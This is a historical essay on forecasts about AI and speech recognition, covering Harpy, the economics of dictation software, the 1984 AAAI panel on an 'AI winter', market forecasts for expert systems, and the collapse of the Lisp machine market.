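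Carnegie Mellon's Harpy program met these targets in September 1976. Its builders compiled the sentences the grammar allowed, with the pronunciations of their words, into one large network. To recognise a sentence, Harpy searched for the path through the network that best matched the sound. At each step it kept only the best path so far and its close rivals, which greatly reduced the computing needed. Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, reports a vocabulary of 1,011 words and a semantic error rate of 5 percent, half the permitted maximum. *Speech understanding systems* (1977), the steering committee's summary, puts the accuracy at 91 percent of sentences from five speakers. A second Carnegie Mellon program, Hearsay-II, had a semantic error rate of 16 percent with the same grammar and ran 2 to 20 times more slowly.

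Harpy was far from being a product. According to KubeDojo, it took 80 times as long to process a sentence as a person took to say it, so a three-second question took four minutes. Carnegie Mellon put the computing cost at about $5 a sentence. A clerk who earned $5 an hour and typed three sentences a minute would have typed the same sentence for less than 3 cents.

The test may also have been easy. One measure of difficulty is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words that could come next at each point in a sentence. Jelinek's *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009) puts it at about 2 for the DARPA test and 7 for the artificial grammar his group at IBM was using. But Jelinek remembered the test as questions about naval ships, whereas Reddy describes a document retrieval task, so the figure of 2 may be for a different test.

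DARPA ended the programme without funding the second five years. According to the National Research Council, nobody had fully settled in advance how to run the tests, so some researchers and DARPA managers believed the programme had failed. J. C. R. Licklider, a former head of the office who had helped set the targets, thought it had met its main objectives but had not produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device".

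Pierce had advised against the programme, and DARPA later stopped funding it. If Roberts remembered correctly, Pierce's reason was that machines could not understand speech, but Harpy could, within narrow limits. Licklider's explanation is closer to the economic claim in Pierce's letter. After spending about 15 million dollars, DARPA had a machine that cost far more to use than a keyboard. The agency did not fund speech recognition on a large scale again until 1984.

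### A typewriter that guesses

IBM's group took a different approach from most of DARPA's contractors, and its work bears directly on Pierce's first claim. Jelinek recalled that the company started the group partly out of fear that computers would soon be powerful enough for every customer, and speech recognition promised to use up a lot of computing. Given a recorded sound *A*, the IBM program looked for the string of words *W* that made the following product as large as possible:

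*P*(*A* | *W*) × *P*(*W*).

The first factor is the probability that a person saying those words would produce that sound. The second is the probability that anybody would say those words. IBM estimated the second factor for natural English largely by counting three-word sequences in a large body of text. "I scream" and "ice cream" sound almost the same, but the counts make "ice cream" much more probable after "a bowl of".

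This is close to Pierce's account of how people listen, since the program also guesses what somebody has probably said, but it guesses by counting and doesn't need a native speaker's intelligence. By 1984 IBM had a system that could take dictation in roughly real time with a 5,000-word vocabulary, if users trained it to their voices and paused between words. According to *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, by Huang, Baker and Reddy, dictation programs of the late 1990s had such large vocabularies that users could not tell which rare words were missing.

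Researchers were slow to give up the idea that transcription requires understanding. In 1989 a Bell Laboratories paper, *Implications of an Early Experiment in Speech Understanding*, called transcription "arguably impossible" without some ability to understand the message. Within ten years people could buy a program that typed ordinary dictation without understanding it. But that program would have been useless on Pierce's noisy train. *Speech Trends and Predictions, or Do We Need Text?* (Price, 1998) said that machines were still significantly worse than people and that even a little noise could severely degrade their performance. Pierce's first claim was therefore wrong about a careful speaker in a quiet office, but it remained true much longer for speech in general.

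### Testing dictation before and after it existed

Before a working dictation machine was available, John Gould and colleagues studied whether people would want one. In *Composing letters with a simulated listening typewriter* (1983), they asked people to compose letters by dictating to simulations of a machine that displayed their words as they spoke. The simulations recognised 1,000 words, 5,000 words or an unlimited vocabulary, and participants spoke either with a pause after every word or without these pauses. The results suggested that some versions could be at least as good as handwriting or ordinary dictation, even for first-time users. Gould and colleagues concluded that a machine with a large vocabulary might be useful even if it required pauses.

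The experiment was a sensible way to study commercial viability before spending money on development, but two things limited what it could predict. It compared the machine with handwriting and dictation, whereas many buyers in the 1990s had a keyboard and could already type. The fault it varied was the size of the vocabulary, but real programs also typed wrong words, which the user had to notice, select and replace.

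In 1999 Clare-Marie Karat and colleagues at IBM measured how much those corrections slowed people using commercial programs that accepted continuous speech. In a single session, 24 people trained the software to their voices, practised, and then copied some texts and composed others. They did similar tasks with a keyboard. The researchers counted time spent on corrections as well as time spent speaking or typing.

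| Task | Dictation, corrected words a minute | Keyboard, corrected words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a text | 13.6 | 32.5 |
| Composing a text | 7.8 | 19.0 |

Copying text by dictation at 13.6 words a minute took 4.4 seconds a word. If people spoke at 100 words a minute, speaking took only 0.6 seconds of that, and hesitation and repairs took the other 3.8. Typing took 1.8 seconds a word. To match typing, users would have needed to cut the time for hesitation and repairs by about two thirds. The participants were new to dictation, so practised users probably did better, and the comparison didn't matter to people who could not type. But for an office worker who could type, the software would not have been worth using even if it were free.

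### The price war

Dictation programs did become much cheaper. *Speech's Price War*, an article in *Speech Technology* by the speech recognition consultants Peter Fleming and Robert Andersen, traces their prices. In 1991 Kurzweil Applied Intelligence sold a system for hospital departments for 20,000 to 30,000 dollars, including the computer and installation. Its competitor Dragon Systems charged about 10,000 dollars without a computer. As personal computers became faster, the programs stopped needing special processor cards, and by about 1996 Kurzweil, Dragon and IBM all offered starter versions for under 100 dollars. Fleming and Andersen wrote that sales had increased but had not "gone wild".

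These prices are not for identical products, since the hospital system came with hardware and some of the starter versions had smaller vocabularies. Even so, the price war was close to a real-world version of the price test. The price fell by much more than a factor of ten, and most people still did not buy. The purchase price was therefore a poor explanation of why dictation sold slowly.

Martin Tuori, a former vice president of Kolvox Communications, which sold software that worked with these programs, put much of the blame on Kurzweil. In Speech Technology's *Desktop Dictation*, he said that Kurzweil had cut its price from $1,000 to $200 before the market was ready, and that sales had not risen enough to make up for the cut. He said most users "did not have an intensive need for talking typewriters".

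The price cuts also changed how people bought the software. Specialist dealers had demonstrated it, explained its limits and sold training. Robin Springer, the consultant who wrote the article, recalled that buyers in 1994 had been fairly satisfied despite having to pause between words. Dealers later reported more complaints even though the programs had improved, and many blamed cheap internet sales, which included none of this help. Buyers still had to learn how to dictate and correct, but the low price no longer covered training.

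Fleming and Andersen thought customers were waiting for continuous speech recognition. Dragon released NaturallySpeaking, which offered it with a vocabulary of 23,000 words, in July 1997, and IBM followed in August with ViaVoice. The National Research Council reports that together they sold more than 75,000 copies by the end of the year, and that analysts expected a worldwide market of 4 billion dollars by 2001. At 200 dollars a copy, that would be 20 million copies a year. The forecast also covered other uses of speech recognition, so it can't be compared directly with the 1997 sales, but sales of desktop software would have had to grow enormously to make up much of that market.

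Tuori's and Springer's explanations agree well with the typing comparison and are good evidence of why dictation disappointed its makers. But both date from about 2004, so they don't show that anyone foresaw the disappointment.

### Lernout & Hauspie

The best-known business failure of the period, the collapse of the Belgian speech technology company Lernout & Hauspie, is weaker evidence about dictation than it seems because it involved fraud. Lernout & Hauspie bought Kurzweil's company in 1997 and Dragon Systems in 2000, paying for Dragon in its own shares. In August 2000 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that some of the Korean companies Lernout & Hauspie had named as customers did little or no business with it. The company filed for bankruptcy protection that November, and a Belgian court convicted its founders of fraud in 2010.

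Fraud can destroy a company whose products sell well, and an honest company with the same products might have shrunk slowly or survived. The false sales are weak evidence of poor demand, since managers have less reason to invent customers when they have enough real ones. Sales of desktop programs, and the reasons people gave for not using them, are better evidence of demand than the bankruptcy.

### Levinson's minority opinion

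Stephen Levinson, a speech researcher at Bell Laboratories, gave the clearest advance warning in *Speech Recognition Technology*, which he wrote after a colloquium in early 1993. Most of the speakers and much of the audience there were very optimistic. They believed that the best experimental systems made only about ten times as many errors as people, that systems with human-like performance would resemble existing ones, and that the technology was already commercially viable.

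Levinson predicted that in the near term speech recognition would be a fragile technology "of relatively small commercial value in very special markets". He expected human-level recognition to be everywhere in 40 to 50 years, between 2033 and 2043, with a vast market. He advised the field to do more basic research and put less effort into selling a deficient technology too early.

One of Levinson's reasons was that people who forecast technology tend to be too optimistic about the near term and too pessimistic about the distant future, as the pioneers of computing had been. His main reason was a technical one, that speech researchers were getting better at turning sounds into words while ignoring what the words meant. He thought that small improvements to such systems were very unlikely to produce machines that could handle ordinary conversation. He compared the field to astronomy before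 Newton, when astronomers could predict the positions of the planets by adding circles to circles but had no account of the forces that moved them.

His other reason was commercial. Most technologies give people an ability they lack, but people already speak extremely well. A machine that makes them speak less naturally takes something away from them, and buyers will compare it with what they can do without it. An obvious example in 1993 was dictation software that made users pause between words.

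Levinson gave a mixed reason, and only part of it held up. He was right about the near-term limit and about the small special markets, which in the 1990s included disabled users and hospitals. The maker of NaturallySpeaking estimated that disabled people still made up 30 percent of its users about ten years later. Levinson was wrong, or at least too strict, about what further progress would require, since speech recognition improved before systems could handle meaning. Huang, Baker and Reddy attribute the later progress to statistical learning, much more data and much cheaper computing. When neural networks cut error rates sharply after 2010, engineers could fit them into the existing statistical systems.

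In 1976 Reddy predicted that it would be possible to build a continuous speech system for 20,000 dollars within ten years. It took longer than he expected, but the eventual systems cost much less.

### How experts' dates moved

Roger Moore of the University of Sheffield surveyed a wider group of specialists every six years from 1997, at a workshop on speech recognition. They estimated when various statements would come true, or answered "never". *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) compiles the five surveys. Each cell below gives the median answer, followed by the share of people who answered "never".

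| Statement | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of new PCs have dictation | 2000, 0% | 2010, 15% | 2015, 6% | 2016, 3% | 2020, 0% |
| Automatic airline booking by telephone is the norm | 2007, 5% | 2010, 14% | 2022, 37% | 2032, 41% | 2030, 5% |
| Recognition matches the average human transcriber | 2020, 9% | 2030, 19% | 2035, 19% | 2030, 4% | 2030, 0% |
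| Most text comes from continuous speech recognition | Not asked | 2100, 47% | Never, 56% | 2050, 21% | 2050, 5% |
| The first twelve statements together | 2010, 17% | 2020, 22% | 2028, 28% | 2025, 17% | 2030, 2% |
| Number of people answering | 81 | 105 | 127 | 61 | 21 |

Between 1997 and 2009, the overall median forecast date moved 18 years later, although only 12 years passed. The first survey took place in the year NaturallySpeaking went on sale. Its participants expected most new PCs to have dictation within three years, and nobody answered "never". As a group, the specialists did not foresee the disappointment in dictation, although they were cautious about much else.

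The 1997 results were so negative overall that the participants agreed not to publish them, because they worried about how funding agencies would react. Moore published them eight years later. This documented case of experts withholding their doubts during a boom makes it more likely that other sceptical forecasts are missing from the record.

The airline statement separates capability from commercial viability unusually well, and it shows that much of the pessimism remaining by 2015 was commercial. Between 2009 and 2015, the share of people who thought recognition would never match a human transcriber fell from 19 to 4 percent, while the share who thought telephone booking would never become the norm rose from 37 to 41 percent. Moore and Marxer (2016), reporting the fourth survey, explain that people considered booking on the web more convenient. Many participants also commented that speech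 technology might work and still go unused, because other interfaces performed better or gave more privacy.

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who founded the dictation company, had predicted that people would create most text by continuous speech recognition by 2009. The specialists' forecasts were much closer to the truth, but their later "never" answers have not lasted well either. In 2009, more than half of them answered "never" about speech-created text, while in 2021 only one of 21 participants (5 percent) did. Because the 2021 survey was so small, its dates deserve less weight than those from the earlier surveys.

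### What made speech products pay

Speech recognition first became profitable on a large scale in telephone services. The brokerage Charles Schwab, for example, gave callers share prices through a system that recognised the names of 13,000 securities. Callers say only a few kinds of thing to such a system, as McCarthy had pointed out in 1969, and they can repeat a name if the machine gets it wrong. The company saves an employee's time on every call and spreads the development cost over a very large number of calls.

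Medicine and law offered another market, because hospitals and law firms were already paying people to type recorded speech. The maker of NaturallySpeaking estimated that the world spent about $16 billion a year on manual transcription in the early 2000s. Dictation software was much more likely to save money for these buyers, who could use it in place of paid typists, than for office workers who did their own typing.

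Speech recognition reached the mass market with smartphones. Apple launched its spoken assistant Siri in 2011, and Google and Microsoft offered similar voice search. Huang, Baker and Reddy describe how such services process speech in large data centres and use the enormous number of queries to improve their models. Better models made fewer errors, which attracted more users and brought in more data. The services were free, and users had nothing to install.

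Phones also made speech more attractive relative to typing, because a small touch screen is slower to type on than a full keyboard. A spoken search is usually only a few words long, so after a mistake the user can try again instead of making a long series of corrections. The user can also speak the request and read the answer on the screen, which Huang, Baker and Reddy consider more natural than listening to it. Recognisers were much better in 2011 than in 1997, but the task was also easier and the alternative, typing on a phone, was slower.

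## Forecasts made at the 1984 AI conference

The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held its 1984 conference in Austin, Texas, in the middle of the boom in expert systems and Lisp machines. Its first conference, in 1980, had drawn about 800 people, most of them researchers and students. Johnson (1984) reports in *Machinery of the Mind* that more than 3,000 came to Austin and that two thirds of them worked outside universities. Salesmen demonstrated products in an exhibition hall, and the association gave out bumper stickers reading "AI: It's for Real".

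The closing session was a panel on whether AI was heading for a dark age. The association's magazine printed the transcript by McDermott and colleagues in the autumn of 1985, about two years before the market for Lisp machines collapsed. The forecasts were therefore published before the bust, although most of them include no date for the predicted events.

### Drew McDermott's worst case

Drew McDermott of Yale University, who chaired the panel, opened by describing a worst case for 1989. Strategic Computing, the Pentagon's programme for self-guided vehicles and other military AI, would collapse. Japan would abandon its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year, half-billion-dollar effort to build intelligent computers. Every start-up would fail, large companies such as Texas Instruments would lose interest, and researchers would rename their projects because nobody would fund anything called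 AI. McDermott said some people already called this scenario an "AI winter".

Drew McDermott thought that neither the AI winter he described nor even a milder version of it was likely. Something like the milder version happened. The Lisp machine market collapsed in 1987 and Strategic Computing cancelled new spending on AI in 1988, but some companies survived and the Japanese project continued into the 1990s. McDermott wasn't necessarily wrong to call this unlikely, since unlikely events sometimes happen, but he can't be counted as having predicted the winter he described.

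### Schank's chain from companies to the Pentagon

Roger Schank, also of Yale, came closest to forecasting a bust outright. He told the audience that a former student had asked him whether doomsday was coming, and that he had said yes. The arrival of big business frightened him. Schlumberger, Xerox, Hewlett-Packard, Texas Instruments, Exxon and others had AI groups, and he did not see where they had found the people. He had concluded that many members of these groups had started by reading a book. Johnson quotes an estimate that American universities awarded only 25 to 30 doctorates in AI a year.

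Schank expected the corporate AI groups to produce less than their employers hoped. He predicted that company presidents would then complain to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense about the millions they had spent. He allowed that AI might be capable of the work and that the groups might even be good, but said the work might take more years than anyone expected. Schank, who had founded two companies himself, worried less about start-ups founded by AI researchers, because these researchers had been forced to learn how to build a product.

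In the discussion, a man from one of the fifty largest American companies offered himself as a counterexample. He said his AI group had four people who knew very little about AI, and that they would pick small applications with some extra value instead of attempting one big success. He thought such steady demand would flatten the cycle of boom and bust. His group was also dropping the term "AI" to keep expectations down. Drew McDermott had listed this kind of renaming as a sign of winter, but it was already happening during the boom. Schank wished he could check on the group in two years.

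Schank gave no other date for his forecast. Texas Instruments and Xerox did later give up Lisp machines, and the Pentagon cut its new spending. The timing fits his chain of events, but it does not show that complaints from company presidents caused the cut.

### Ohlander and the price of failed projects

Ron Ohlander, who managed AI funding at DARPA, made the most specific forecast. He expected a shakeout "in the not too distant future" among expert system companies and makers of AI machines. He also expected government funding to hold steady or grow.

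Ohlander based this on three years at the Naval Electronic Systems Command, where nearly every computer project had run into trouble. Many failed, and others went over budget or arrived late. The Navy kept buying because a few successes were important enough to justify it. He said good people were so scarce that the government paid a high price for each project and often paid for several attempts at the same system.

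If an attempt costs *C* and succeeds with probability *p*, a buyer who keeps trying until one works will pay *C*/*p* on average. When two attempts in three fail, a system priced at 1 million dollars costs an average of 3 million. Ohlander did not explain why companies would suffer more than government programmes, but this extra cost may be one reason. A navy may pay three times the price for something it can't get any other way, while a bank can usually keep employing its staff instead.

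The shakeout came in both areas he named, starting with Lisp machine makers. Expert system firms were among the AI vendors that "came and went by the dozens" between 1988 and 1993, according to the *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, a US government study.

Ohlander was too confident that DARPA would keep funding AI. An audience member asked whether the agency might drop its new programme as it had dropped speech recognition in the 1970s. He replied that politics had ended the speech programme, because people in the agency had wanted to do new things, and that there was no chance of a repeat. He cited the strong support of the agency's director. Such support can end when the director leaves, and four years later Strategic Computing stopped new spending on AI.

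### Chandrasekaran's dusk

B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University expected an "AI dusk", in which the bubble would shrink a little and become less fragile. He thought that useful products would be about 10 percent AI and 90 percent other things. Most would organise knowledge and make it available, with very little problem solving. He compared AI to biotechnology, where people had made incredible claims five years earlier but the companies had not gone bust. He rejected a comparison with machine translation, which he thought had rested on too few ideas.

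He saw two dangers. The first was that many people believed a simple design would do anything if given 30,000 rules or a faster computer. The second was that others treated building an expert system as ordinary engineering, when it required careful analysis of what the expert knew. Some people could do that analysis and others, with the same tools, could not, and AI would get the blame for their failures. He later added that a company might finish the analysis and find it needed no expert system, because eighteen rules covered the whole subject.

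The word "dusk" describes what happened to expert systems better than what happened to Lisp machines. The government assessment found that the revenue of companies selling packaged AI more than doubled between 1988 and 1993, and that 70 to 80 percent of the 500 largest American companies used AI to some degree, but it also found the market unprofitable. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, writing after the bust had begun, called expert systems "mildly successful" in industry but said they had not met the industry's expectations.

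### John McDermott's case against a bust

John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University had built R1, a program that Digital Equipment Corporation used to check orders for its computers. He doubted that disappointment would lead to a loss of funding. Customers might wrongly believe that AI could do almost anything, that their staff could learn to build a system in a day, that every project would succeed, or that a finished system would never make a mistake. He argued that they would learn otherwise and keep paying, as long as a reasonable share of the systems helped them.

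A member of the audience asked for examples of successful systems other than R1 and said, "I don't see any." John McDermott named several but did not know how much money they saved. He predicted that the list would be much longer in a few years, and it was. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported that IBM had 50 such systems in use and that the chemical company Du Pont had 200 and expected 2,000 by 1990.

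Useful systems were not enough to prevent the bust, partly because they came to run on cheaper computers. Du Pont's AI director explained the company's success by saying that the technology had become affordable and that even the most sophisticated systems now ran on personal computers. John McDermott had asked whether customers would turn against AI, but customers who were pleased with expert systems could still stop buying the expensive machines on which the first ones had run.

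An unnamed mathematician in the audience saw "a potential bust coming" because other fields had gone through the same thing. In the early 1960s universities could not train mathematicians fast enough, but by the end of the decade many with doctorates could find no work in mathematics. His forecast was right, though it required no knowledge of AI and he said nothing about what AI could do or what it cost.

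### Sorting the panel's reasons

The price test and the perfect-machine test assume a finished machine, but companies in 1984 often bought a toolkit and had their own staff build the expert system. The table therefore treats the toolkit as the machine. Even with a flawless toolkit, somebody would still have to interview the experts and decide what to put into it.

| Reason for expecting trouble | Gone at a tenth of the price? | Still there with a perfect toolkit? | Category |
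|---|---|---|---|
| Drew McDermott: customers expect too much | In part | No | Mixed |
| Schank: company groups know too little AI | No | Yes | Commercial viability (integration cost) |
| Schank: nobody knows how to capture all an expert knows | No | No | Near-term capability limit |
| Ohlander: scarce staff and failed attempts make systems expensive | Yes | In part | Commercial viability (cost of development) |
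| Chandrasekaran: more rules will not rescue a simple design | No | No | Near-term capability limit |
| Chandrasekaran: few people can analyse what an expert knows | No | Yes | Commercial viability (integration cost) |

Schank's second reason comes from a conversation with a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert system companies. The developer believed an expert system contained everything a person knew. Schank told him, "we don't know how to do that yet." The word "yet" makes this a near-term limit. Schank had also lowered his expectations for his own research. Ten years earlier he had thought he could solve certain problems in ten years, and now he said he might not solve them in fifty.

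Schank's forecast about company groups is harder to classify. When he said the work might take longer than anyone expected, he could have meant that the groups would be slow or that the methods were not ready. The first reading fits better with his long complaint about the groups' training.

Nobody on the panel gave a capability ceiling as a reason to expect a bust. This is less surprising given Muehlhauser's finding that the hype of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow, commercially useful expert systems rather than machines with human-level intelligence. The panel's forecasts only allow a comparison between commercial reasons and near-term technical limits. Both kinds of reason were sound, since expert systems did not capture everything their experts knew, and adding rules did not change that. But the commercial reasons were more useful for predicting who would be hurt. Companies bought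 expert systems for years without believing that the programs contained a whole expert, so Schank's point about knowledge did not indicate when they would stop.

### The warning credited to Marvin Minsky

Popular accounts credit the 1984 warning to Schank and Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT. One of these accounts, the encyclopedia article *AI winter* (version archived in October 2014), describes a winter as a chain reaction in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press, funders make severe cuts, and serious research ends.

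Minsky was not on the panel. The transcript mentions him once, as a guest at a seminar Isaac Asimov held in New York state the same week. Some later retellings replace Minsky with John McDermott, who had argued that funding would last. The panel also did not describe the chain reaction. Schank called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant", because people had believed for twenty years that computers could already do what he was working on. The journalist on the panel, Mitch Waldrop of *Science*, expected sensational coverage to blow over and was unsure how much it affected serious decision makers.

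Johnson heard Minsky give a tutorial at the conference on how intelligence might emerge from many simple processes. *Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1985), a report by the market research firm INPUT, quotes Minsky at Austin calling AI "shockingly deficient" in theories of machine learning and accusing researchers of avoiding hard problems. In the Associated Press's *A Reasonable Expectation* (1986), he said that machines with emotions were "just a matter of time".

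None of these remarks is a prediction that money would be lost. Minsky may have warned of that elsewhere in 1984, but his remarks on record from that year are a criticism of research priorities. That criticism has held up, since programs that learn have replaced hand-written rules in most of AI.

### Written warnings from 1984 to 1987

INPUT's report contains a fuller forecast than any made on the panel. INPUT based its outline on an observation by Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician, that people first overrate a new technology and then undervalue it. INPUT thought expert systems were still in the first stage. Toolkits and Lisp machines would sell well for a time, first to universities and then to large software companies. Several major projects would then fail. More than 95 percent of the time, companies would use expert systems on problems that other methods could solve better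 and more cheaply. The systems that worked would need too much machine time and too many staff, and everyone involved would eventually undervalue them.

Most of these reasons are commercial. INPUT was particularly worried about maintenance, which it put at more than 60 percent of the lifetime cost of ordinary software. It expected expert systems to cost even more to maintain because the work required a rare skill. INPUT also gave a capability reason for this expense. The programs could not learn or detect the limits of their knowledge, so people had to keep correcting them.

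INPUT got the order of events about right but gave no dates. It also judged the depth of the bust fairly well, saying that lack of money would not force expert systems back into the universities for another 20 or 30 years. Its report cited a February 1985 article in a Palo Alto newspaper about investors losing patience with AI software companies, few of which had made money. The article blamed technical problems and conflicting ideas about the market.

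Gary Martins, a persistent critic, published "The Overselling of Expert Systems" in the computer magazine *Datamation* on 1 November 1984. His argument is easiest to follow in a later article, *Smoke and Mirrors* (Martins, 1987), where he cites the earlier piece for a detailed account of why programming with rules does not work. He wrote there that businesses had tried the method in the 1960s, when it was called decision tables, and had abandoned it. Almost every programming language already had an "if... then" statement, so he saw no reason to pay extra for a language that offered little else. He described the finished systems as buggy, badly documented and impossible to maintain.

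Martins gave both commercial and capability reasons, but emphasized cost and cheaper alternatives. His 1987 article may not have been a forecast. It appeared in August of the year the Lisp machine market collapsed, and he advised readers not to buy but did not say that others would stop buying. He also overstated his case by writing that only "a mere handful" of systems worked even modestly, when Du Pont was on its way to hundreds. *Expert Systems: Perils and Promise* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) was less harsh. It compared "unrealistic expectations" with the results of actual projects and offered guidelines for choosing better ones.

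Military specialists predicted a fall more directly. Marsh (1986), in *Guide to Defense & Aerospace Expert Systems*, reports that instructors at a course in Los Angeles said AI was heading for "another stumble but will survive". They blamed too much hype and too little performance. Like Ohlander, they expected government research money to continue, but they said industry's money would taper off. They said a new researcher with a doctorate earned $75,000 to $85,000 a year, and support for one Symbolics computer could cost another $20,000 to $30,000.

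Marsh's guide also contains a capability argument by Mike McCown of the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center. He wrote that expert systems could not deal with anything their builders had not explicitly described, so specialists had to update them continually. He thought that the usual practice of representing knowledge as separate, clearly defined items was "fundamentally incapable" of solving the problem of learning. He suggested distributed representation, in which a program stores a concept as a pattern spread over many units. The limit he described applied to one kind of machine, and so far he has been right about it. Modern neural networks use distributed representations and learn from examples. McCown also linked the limit to a commercial problem, since a program that can't generalise needs constant and expensive maintenance.

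### What the market forecasters expected

Optimists gave figures and dates that later readers could check. At the time of the Austin conference, Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who had helped found two expert system companies, was citing a Denver research firm's forecast that AI software would be a business worth $1.5 billion a year by 1990. He pointed out that this would be $150 million each if divided among ten companies. The Government of Canada (1985) wrote that the world market for expert systems could pass US$1.2 billion within five years.

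The consulting firm Arthur D. Little estimated that "thinking" computers would be a $126 billion business by 2005, the Associated Press reported. Robert McArthur, a specialist at the firm, was more cautious about the products then available. According to Marsh, he told a seminar that in a dozen or more projects, no toolkit had been enough by itself to build a useful expert system. Customers would still need programmers, a cost that salesmen often failed to mention.

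INPUT published both a sceptical and an optimistic forecast for AI in one year. The contents page of *Information Services Markets* (1985), its forecast for AI from 1985 to 1990, lists a section called "AI Market Exploding". The two reports need not conflict, because the sceptical one also expected toolkits to sell well at first and the failures to come later. But a reader who bought only one report would have had a very different idea of the risk depending on which it was.

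The most detailed forecast came from DM Data, an Arizona consulting firm. It put sales of expert system software at 74 million dollars in 1985 and expected them to almost double in 1986, pass 380 million two years later and reach 810 million by 1990, an average growth rate of about 61 percent a year. *Software Gang Puts 'Experts' in the Office*, a 1986 Los Angeles Times article that printed the figures, called the later ones speculative and pointed to signs that the market was cooling. Symbolics had warned of lower earnings, and the expert system company Teknowledge expected a quarterly loss. Teknowledge's shares were still selling for about 100 times its annual profit.

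IntelliCorp, the largest of the four leading toolkit companies, had sales of 18.6 million dollars in the year to June 1986. Its sales would have had to grow eightfold in about four years to reach Feigenbaum's average of 150 million by 1990. Only one company selling packaged AI had sales of more than 40 million in 1993, according to the government assessment.

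## The collapse of the Lisp machine market

In 1986 customers spent about $200 million on Lisp machines. Symbolics, a Massachusetts company that several MIT researchers had helped start in 1980, received 58 percent of that. Its main rivals were Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI) with 13 percent, Texas Instruments with 12 percent and Xerox with 9 percent, according to *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips 1999), a thesis on 1980s AI companies. In 1991 Symbolics was the only one of the four still selling Lisp machines.

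### Why Lisp needed its own computer

In the 1970s most AI researchers ran Lisp on the PDP-10, a large computer that many people used at once. Weinreb, a co-founder of Symbolics, recalls in *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI* that fifteen people at MIT's AI laboratory shared a one-megahertz processor and two megabytes of memory.

The PDP-10's word size suited Lisp. Lisp stores data as lists, which are chains of cells, and each cell contains two addresses, one for an item and one for the next cell. The PDP-10 had 18-bit addresses and 36-bit words of memory, so a cell fitted exactly into one word. But 18 bits can number only 262,144 locations, and by the middle of the decade AI programs needed more. *HOPL2 Uncut*, Gabriel and Steele's history of the language, explains that with longer addresses a cell no longer fitted into one word, and programmers had to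 redesign nearly all of Lisp's internal data structures. The PDP-10's manufacturer then abandoned it for the VAX, which had a much larger address space but handled large Lisp programs badly.

Richard Greenblatt started a project at MIT in 1974 to build computers for Lisp at less than $70,000 each.

The first was the type tag. In most languages the programmer declares that a variable will hold, say, a whole number. In Lisp the same variable can hold a number at one moment and a list the next, so the computer has to check the types of two values before adding them. An ordinary computer needed extra instructions for every check. A Lisp machine set aside a few bits of each word (four out of 32 in the early design) to record its data type. The hardware read these tags while doing the addition, and stopped only if the types were wrong.

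The second advantage was help with memory. Lisp programs constantly create new lists and abandon old ones, so a routine called a garbage collector has to find the abandoned lists and free their space. On an ordinary computer, the program stopped while the collector ran. Special hardware allowed the two to run at the same time. This advantage arrived late. The MIT machines had no garbage collector for years, and when one appeared, users preferred to turn it off. A later collector at Symbolics worked much better.

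A Lisp machine gave each programmer a whole computer, with a large screen, a mouse and tools for correcting a program while it was running. Russell Noftsker, who ran Symbolics for most of the 1980s, claimed that this made a programmer ten times as productive as on other computers, according to *Symbolics, Inc*, a study of the company's failure by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues. Around 1980 buyers had few alternatives, because general-purpose workstations, powerful computers for one person, had hardly appeared.

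### How the advantage went

First, ordinary chips became cheaper and faster. Workstation makers such as Sun Microsystems and Apollo bought processors from companies that sold them in huge numbers and could afford to improve them quickly. Lisp machine makers designed their own processors for a few thousand customers. Withington (1991), a Symbolics engineer, says in *The Lisp Machine* that this small market kept the Lisp machine makers a few generations behind in chip technology. Suppose a Lisp machine's design made it four times as fast as an ordinary computer with chips of the same age. If chips doubled in speed every 18 months, a Lisp machine with chips three years older would have lost its entire lead.

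Lisp compilers, which turn Lisp into a processor's own instructions, also improved. Hewlett-Packard announced a Lisp development system for its general-purpose workstations in 1985, according to Cagan's description of the product. Weinreb thought the new versions of Lisp were not quite as good as his company's but "good enough for most purposes".

In July 1987 Sun launched the Sun-4, which ran 10 million instructions a second. Dow Jones News Service's *Sun Microsystems Introduces Sun-4 Series Of Workstations* (1987) reports the company's claim that it matched a VAX 8800 at a tenth of the price. That speed can't be compared directly with a Lisp machine's, because one Lisp machine instruction could do the work of several ordinary ones, but people who used both kinds of machine have compared them. The programmer Paul Graham, in a comment reprinted by Lemonodor (2007), wrote that Lisp ran as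 fast on a Sun as on a Symbolics. Tarver (2006) remembered a comparison from about 1990 in which Lisp machines were at most twice as fast. Withington maintained in 1991 that Lisp machines still ran Lisp at least as fast as the latest workstations. Two of these accounts are recollections and the third comes from an employee, but all three suggest that any remaining lead was small.

Lisp machines were also becoming cheaper and faster. The table's prices come from Phillips, from Graylin and colleagues, and from a May 1988 engineers' newspaper article that Horton (1988) reprinted in *Re: Symbolics stock*. The speeds are for Texas Instruments' machines, relative to the company's first model.

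| Year | Machine | Price | Speed at running Lisp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Symbolics' first machine | About $140,000 | No figure |
| 1984 | Texas Instruments Explorer | $40,000 | 1 |
| 1985 | Xerox 1185 | $9,995 | No figure |
| 1988 | Symbolics 3600 series | $36,000 to $125,000 | Best models faster than workstations |
| 1988 | Texas Instruments Explorer II | Over $50,000 | About 5 |
| 1988 | Texas Instruments microExplorer | $15,000 to $25,000 | About 2.5 |
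| 1988 | Sun workstation | From $14,000 | Good enough for writing Lisp programs |

The microExplorer, a Macintosh with a Lisp processor added, delivered four to almost seven times as much speed per dollar as the Explorer of 1984. That would be a success for most technologies over four years, but a Sun cost no more and could also run a large and growing stock of other software. Sun said at the launch of the Sun-4 that more than 90 software companies had moved their products to it or planned to.

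### Writing a program and running it

Weinreb divides Symbolics' customers into people who wrote programs and people who only wanted to run programs others had written. The company did well with the first group and knew it needed the second to grow. But only one firm, ICAD, which made engineering design software, sold a product that ran solely on Symbolics machines. Other software companies did not want to tell each customer to buy a special computer.

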